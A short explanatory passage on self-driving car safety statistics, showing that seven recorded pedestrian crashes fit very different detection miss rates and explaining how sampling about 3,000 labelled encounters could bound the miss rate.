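| Miss rate per encounter | Chance that a miss leads to an injury | Expected crashes in 271.3 million encounters |
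|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 39 | 7 |

The crash record fits both rows equally well, although their miss rates differ by a factor of 1,000. If crashes are independent, the seven recorded give a 95% upper limit of 4.8 crashes per 100 million miles. This limit also applies to misses that led to such a crash. It may not hold if the cars drive faster, because the same miss would leave less time to brake.

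To measure the miss rate itself, the operator would have to draw random encounters from the recorded drives, label them using later frames and other sensors, and count how often the software failed to report the pedestrian in time. About 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would be enough for a limit of one in 1,000, if the annotators overlook far fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000.
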